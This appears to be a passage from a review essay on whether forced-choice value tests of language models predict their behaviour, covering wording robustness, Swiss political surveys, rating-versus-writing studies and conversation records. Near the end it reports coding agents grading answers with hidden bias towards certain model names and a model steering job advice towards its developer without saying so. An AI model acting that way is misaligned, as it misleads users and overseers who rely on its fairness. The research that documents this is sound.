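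In older models, the effect of small changes could be enormous. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study of self-driving cars and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preference. Some newer models are much steadier. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote their gamble in 37 ways, and the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly moved, even by a hundredth of a token, once the researchers set aside the most extreme fifth of the results. Claude Opus 5 still varied by 0.86 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the reverse.)

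Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models answer questions about gambles so consistently because a gamble has an average payoff that a model can calculate however the question is worded. Moral dilemmas have no such number, and when Wang and Koch reworded some of theirs twice, a model's most likely answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Many of the changes may have been a single step on the seven-point scale, so the models didn't necessarily reverse their judgement that often.

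Flipped verdicts and changed averages also need separate baselines, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The hypothetical 15 points are a change in shares, so they should be compared with the 1.1 to 2.5 points that Blandfort and colleagues found when they repeated their questions, plus whatever paraphrasing adds.

Suppose that rewording typically changes the share in each of the four versions by 5 points, independently of the others. An interaction measured with one wording per version would then have an extra standard error of 10 points, and a result of 15 could easily be due to phrasing alone. With ten wordings per version, the extra error falls to about 3 points. For each version, ten wordings with 100 replies each would therefore be far more informative than one wording with 1,000 replies.

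## Whether forced answers predict behaviour in ordinary use

Even if forbidding refusal changes a model's answers, those answers could still predict its behaviour in ordinary use. A driving test also takes place under unusual conditions, with an examiner in the car, but it is useful if people who fail it would drive badly alone. An evaluator could similarly defend a forced "disagree" on the tax proposition by showing that models that give this answer also write better arguments for taxing the rich or recommend candidates who would do so.

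Researchers have compared forced answers with votes on real laws, choices in stories, written replies and the effort models put into their work. Forced answers often predict these poorly. But in most comparisons the other task also required the model to take a position, so they mainly test whether one forced answer predicts another.

### A questionnaire and a ballot

Swiss voters can fill in a questionnaire called Smartvote to find candidates who share their views, and they vote on individual proposals in national referenda several times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used both to test language models. It put the 75 Smartvote questions to 72 models, 66 of which gave usable results. It also gave nine leading models official information on 48 referenda from 2021 to 2026 and required them to vote yes or no.

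The prompts required one of four degrees of agreement on the questionnaire and one of two votes on the referenda, with no abstention or elaboration allowed. Barmettler excluded four models that still refused more than a quarter of the questionnaire, and scored the remaining missing answers as the neutral midpoint. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in the main version, which left eight models for the comparison.

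On the questionnaire, the models tended to agree most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. On the referenda, most models agreed more with centrist parties than with any others. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which way it leaned on the referenda (correlation −0.25), but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6.

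Barmettler suggests that models favour progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. That may be right, but the questionnaire was fairly concrete too. One question asks about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questionnaire's prompts included arguments for and against, whereas the main version of the referendum test gave only a short summary. The two tests also covered different proposals, which could explain part of the shift.

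Memory could also explain the move towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that it can't. GPT-5.4 voted with the eventual majority on 97.9% of the referenda, and it may have read the results in its training text. A model that copied the results would agree most with the parties that win most often, and in a country governed by broad coalitions, those are likely to be near the centre. The models did about as well on votes held after their release, which is evidence against memory, but for two of them this check covered only eight votes.

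Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so a left-right score can't show their tendency to reject proposals of either kind. If Grok also opposed most changes in conversation, that would matter more to a voter asking for advice than its place on the political spectrum.

The refusals also depended on details that a single forced test would miss. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 98% to 13% when it received the full German booklet instead of the summary, as one would expect if it declined because it lacked information. But a lack of information can't explain why it refused only 54% of the time when given the short summary in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers.

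### Ratings, choices and written replies

Other studies kept the subject the same but changed the model's task. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) took 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and had GPT-4 write scenes in which people act on one answer or the other. In a scene for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. Nine openly available chat models answered the survey questions and separately rated how much they favoured each action.

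The researchers extracted the survey answers from the probability of each option's label, from the probability of the label together with its text, and from replies the model wrote. None of these methods predicted the ratings well. Most of the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, and some of the smaller models showed no reliable correlation or a negative one. Even at 0.4, the survey answers would account for only 16% of the variation in how the models rated the actions.

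Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods give limited insight into how models behave. Their results are only indirect evidence of this, because rating a stranger's decision about a care home is closer to answering another survey question than to behaviour. Unreliable survey answers also lower a correlation, whatever the model's values are. When they corrected for models' tendency to pick particular option labels, the correlation for the largest Llama model rose from 0.33 to 0.38.

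All of the survey prompts told the model to select an option, and one began the model's reply for it with "Certainly! I would select option". If a written reply contained no valid option, the researchers divided it equally among all the options, so a refusal counted as an evenly mixed opinion.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared ratings, choices and written answers on the same 5,144 situations. The models first rated each suggested response separately, on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They then chose between pairs of responses, in both orders, and wrote their own answer without seeing the suggestions. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network. In the paired choices, it picked a different response every one of the eight times that response was offered, and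 its own answer recommended a divorce lawyer.

A model's ratings predict its forced choices between the same responses. Of the 35 model set-ups, 17 gave enough usable replies to compare the two. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher, and ten passed every statistical check. In a typical one of these ten, the choice matched the ratings about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure counts tied ratings as half a match, so if three pairs in ten were tied, the model would have followed its ratings in about 83% of the rest.

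Ratings and choices seem to agree less with written answers than with each other. The researchers used software to label every response with ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, and ranked the values separately for each task. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and written answers, and 0.43 for ratings and written answers.

Part of this difference may come from the labelling. The ratings and choices concerned the same prewritten responses, so a labelling error would affect both rankings and make them look more alike. The written answers were new texts, with their own labelling errors. These errors could be large, since one labelling program found no values in 47% of the written answers while four others found some in at least 96%. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat the figures as exploratory and don't claim to have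 shown whether a model has one set of values across all three tasks.

Even the written answers weren't fully free, because the prompt asked the model to describe "what should be done and why". A model that set out both sides without choosing would not have followed that instruction. The study also left out commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, as *GYROval* points out, because it needed access to the models' internal activity.

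A further test had the models choose between their own written answers and the prewritten ones. On a scale from −1 (always chooses the prewritten response) to 1 (always chooses its own), the median score was 0.79. A model may simply favour text in its own style, but the result also suggests that an evaluator's list often leaves out the response the model would be most likely to choose.

ConflictScope, a test by Liu and colleagues (2026), generates situations in which two values conflict. Another language model then plays a user who brings the problem to the model under test, which is closer to an ordinary chat than a multiple-choice question is. When models picked an action from a list, they tended to favour protective values, such as avoiding harm. In open-ended replies to the simulated users, their rankings shifted towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy. A multiple-choice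 test would therefore overstate how protective these models are with users. Some of the shift may reflect compromises that the list didn't offer, because an open-ended reply can partly serve both values, for instance by answering a risky question and adding a warning.

### The task around the choice

People often ask a model for writing that requires a judgement, without asking for that judgement directly. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put forced choices inside such tasks. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to choose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth condition, they received only the question. The models could reason before answering but always had to finish with A or B.

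In one set of questions, models chose which of two countries was better in some respect, such as having a more interesting culture. Across all models and questions, 37% of the comparisons between two conditions showed a statistically reliable difference in the choices. For the larger of two Llama models, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers reworded the prompt and 5% when they changed the randomness of the model's output. Many value evaluations include a check that rewording the prompt doesn't change the results, but a model could pass that check and still answer differently inside a real task.

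Every model leaned more towards richer countries than its average across all five conditions when it received only the question, and more towards poorer ones when it was writing a video script. Evaluators who use the bare question because it seems neutral are therefore measuring one condition among many, and few users ask bare A-or-B questions.

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the utility experiment of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between conditions. A model that preferred curing Alzheimer's disease to owing money did so whatever it was writing. Finer comparisons were less stable, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of preventing AI self-modification against preventing one death, which was tested for each of seven world regions. Preventing self-modification ranked higher for six of the regions when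 the task was a school essay, but for none in the news, Reddit and bare-question conditions.

The ratio between two outcomes' utilities also changed with the task. For a typical pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread would appear even if the task had no effect, because five imprecise estimates of the same ratio would still differ. A ratio can also vary widely when the utility in its denominator is close to zero. Forced choices therefore seem to be a good guide to which of two very different outcomes a model will favour in another task, but not to exactly how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

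In a smaller experiment without forced choices, nine models wrote freely on 100 topics in the same five conditions, and the researchers scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' rankings on each trait changed between conditions, but the median difference from the baseline was only 0.3 percentage points. A large change in ranking can therefore reflect a difference too small for readers to notice.

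### Preferences that carry over and preferences that don't

A preference may affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman had blind judges compare models' writing for a reward they ranked highly with their writing for one they ranked low. The writing for the preferred reward won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect better work, since writing produced after a plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Offering to fund a harmful cause made the writing worse, and it won only 40.5% of comparisons against writing with no such consequence.

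This is good evidence that the fitted preferences didn't motivate these models to write better. It is much weaker evidence about whether the preferences affect the models' advice, because a person can prefer one charity to another and still write equally good essays for both. Zhou and Ackerman describe research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

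Preferences can also fail to predict decisions in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers outside a set of games, then used them to predict the outcomes of the games' final rounds, where no later moves could affect a decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive. Their errors about the partner's money and the environment varied in size by game and model.

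However, some stated preferences closely predict other choices. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't agree with friends on a weekend plan offered two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity, even though the picks were supposed to be random.

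The correlation measures how closely the picks followed the ratings, but not how large the effect was. Models also tended to give high ratings to the activities they judged best for the user, so they may have been choosing what would help the user. Two Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, and giving GPT-5.5 a coin-flipping tool cut the correlation to 0.14. Still, the result is a serious counterexample to the claim that a model's stated values are unrelated to what it does for users. The task also resembles those in which forced answers predict behaviour best, because the ratings and picks concern the same activities and the user expects a choice.

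### What real conversations can show

The most direct way to learn which values a model expresses in ordinary use is to read what it tells its users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude on behalf of Anthropic and catalogued the values they found. Zhang and colleagues later used that catalogue to build their difficult requests. It includes values such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft", which a political questionnaire would not measure.

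Conversation records can show how often users ask for an opinion on taxing the rich, how often the model declines, and how often users then insist. An evaluator could use these figures to work out how much weight to give a forced answer when estimating ordinary behaviour. The records also include views a model expresses without being asked, for example while helping to edit a speech.

Such records are much less useful for explaining why a model wrote what it did. If three-quarters of the people who asked Claude for help with an essay on taxing the rich wanted to argue in favour, Claude would write three essays for higher taxes for every one against, even if it had no view and wrote both equally well. Comparing two assistants has the same problem, since a model used mainly by programmers will express different values from one used mainly by novelists. Rare but important situations may be missing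 from the records, and outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private.

Sending every model the same requests can solve the problem of different users. The Alignment Forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* used requests built by Zhang and colleagues, and ranked each model's values by how strongly its free replies expressed them. The rankings were then used to predict which of two values a model would favour in comparisons that hadn't gone into the ranking. They were right 62.4% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok 4, where guessing would give 50%. Evaluators can therefore get a fairly consistent ranking from some models without forcing an answer, although o4-mini's ranking predicted only a little better than guessing. The new comparisons also came from artificial requests, so the accuracy could be lower in everyday conversations.

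### Matching the test to the use

Some deployed systems don't let the model decline. A developer's software may accept only labels from a fixed list, or a business's system prompt may tell the model to reach a decision every time. For these systems, a forced test is more realistic than one that allows refusal. The obedience experiments are a reminder that such orders can change what a model does to people, as well as making it answer.

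| Use | Can the model usually decline? | Test that resembles it more |
|---|---|---|
| Open chat | Yes | Free, with a follow-up from a user who insists |
| Advice | Yes, unless the user demands a pick | Free, scored on the whole reply |
| Writing | It can refuse the task, but seldom has to give its own view | Free, with matching requests from both sides |
| Automated sorting | Only if the list of labels allows it | Forced, with the system's own labels and material |

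In open chat, the model is free to decline, but some users insist on an answer. An evaluation imitates these users better by sending a second message that asks for a straight answer than by forbidding refusal in the opening prompt.

Another reason to test advice without forcing an answer is that a model can influence a decision without stating an opinion. Betley and colleagues had a user ask for research papers that would help with choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, which makes the duller job look more attractive. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, which developed the model, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A forced question about which company the model prefers might not have revealed this difference,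 because the model could have answered that it had no preference.

When a user asks a model to write something, the quality of the text matters more than the model's opinion. A model that picks "disagree" on the tax proposition might still write an excellent speech against taxing the rich. An evaluator can check this by requesting speeches on both sides and comparing them, as Anthropic did in its test of even-handedness.

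Automated grading is a common job that requires a choice. Betley and colleagues tested it with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model work with files and run commands. The agents had to pick the best of four answers to each question and write their picks to a file. One model had produced all four answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models, so an unbiased grader would pick each name 25% of the time. Both agents favoured the names of more capable models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code also favoured its own company, picking answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and to GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured its own company on general questions but not on the proofs.

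The agents gave users no sign that the names had affected their grades. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, while telling them exactly which two columns to load removed it in both. The experiment is realistic because it copies the material, tools and required output of a real job. A forced personality or politics questionnaire copies only the requirement to choose, so it would poorly represent even a system that never lets the model decline.

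The list of labels also matters. Suppose a newspaper has a model sort 10,000 readers' letters into "for" and "against" taxing the rich, and 1,000 of them are ambiguous. If the model labels 700 of the ambiguous letters "against", opposition looks two percentage points higher than it would with an even split. An evaluator could detect this lean by giving the model ambiguous letters and the same two labels. If the newspaper added the label "unclear", the evaluator would have to add it to the test too, because the sorting system would no longer force an answer.
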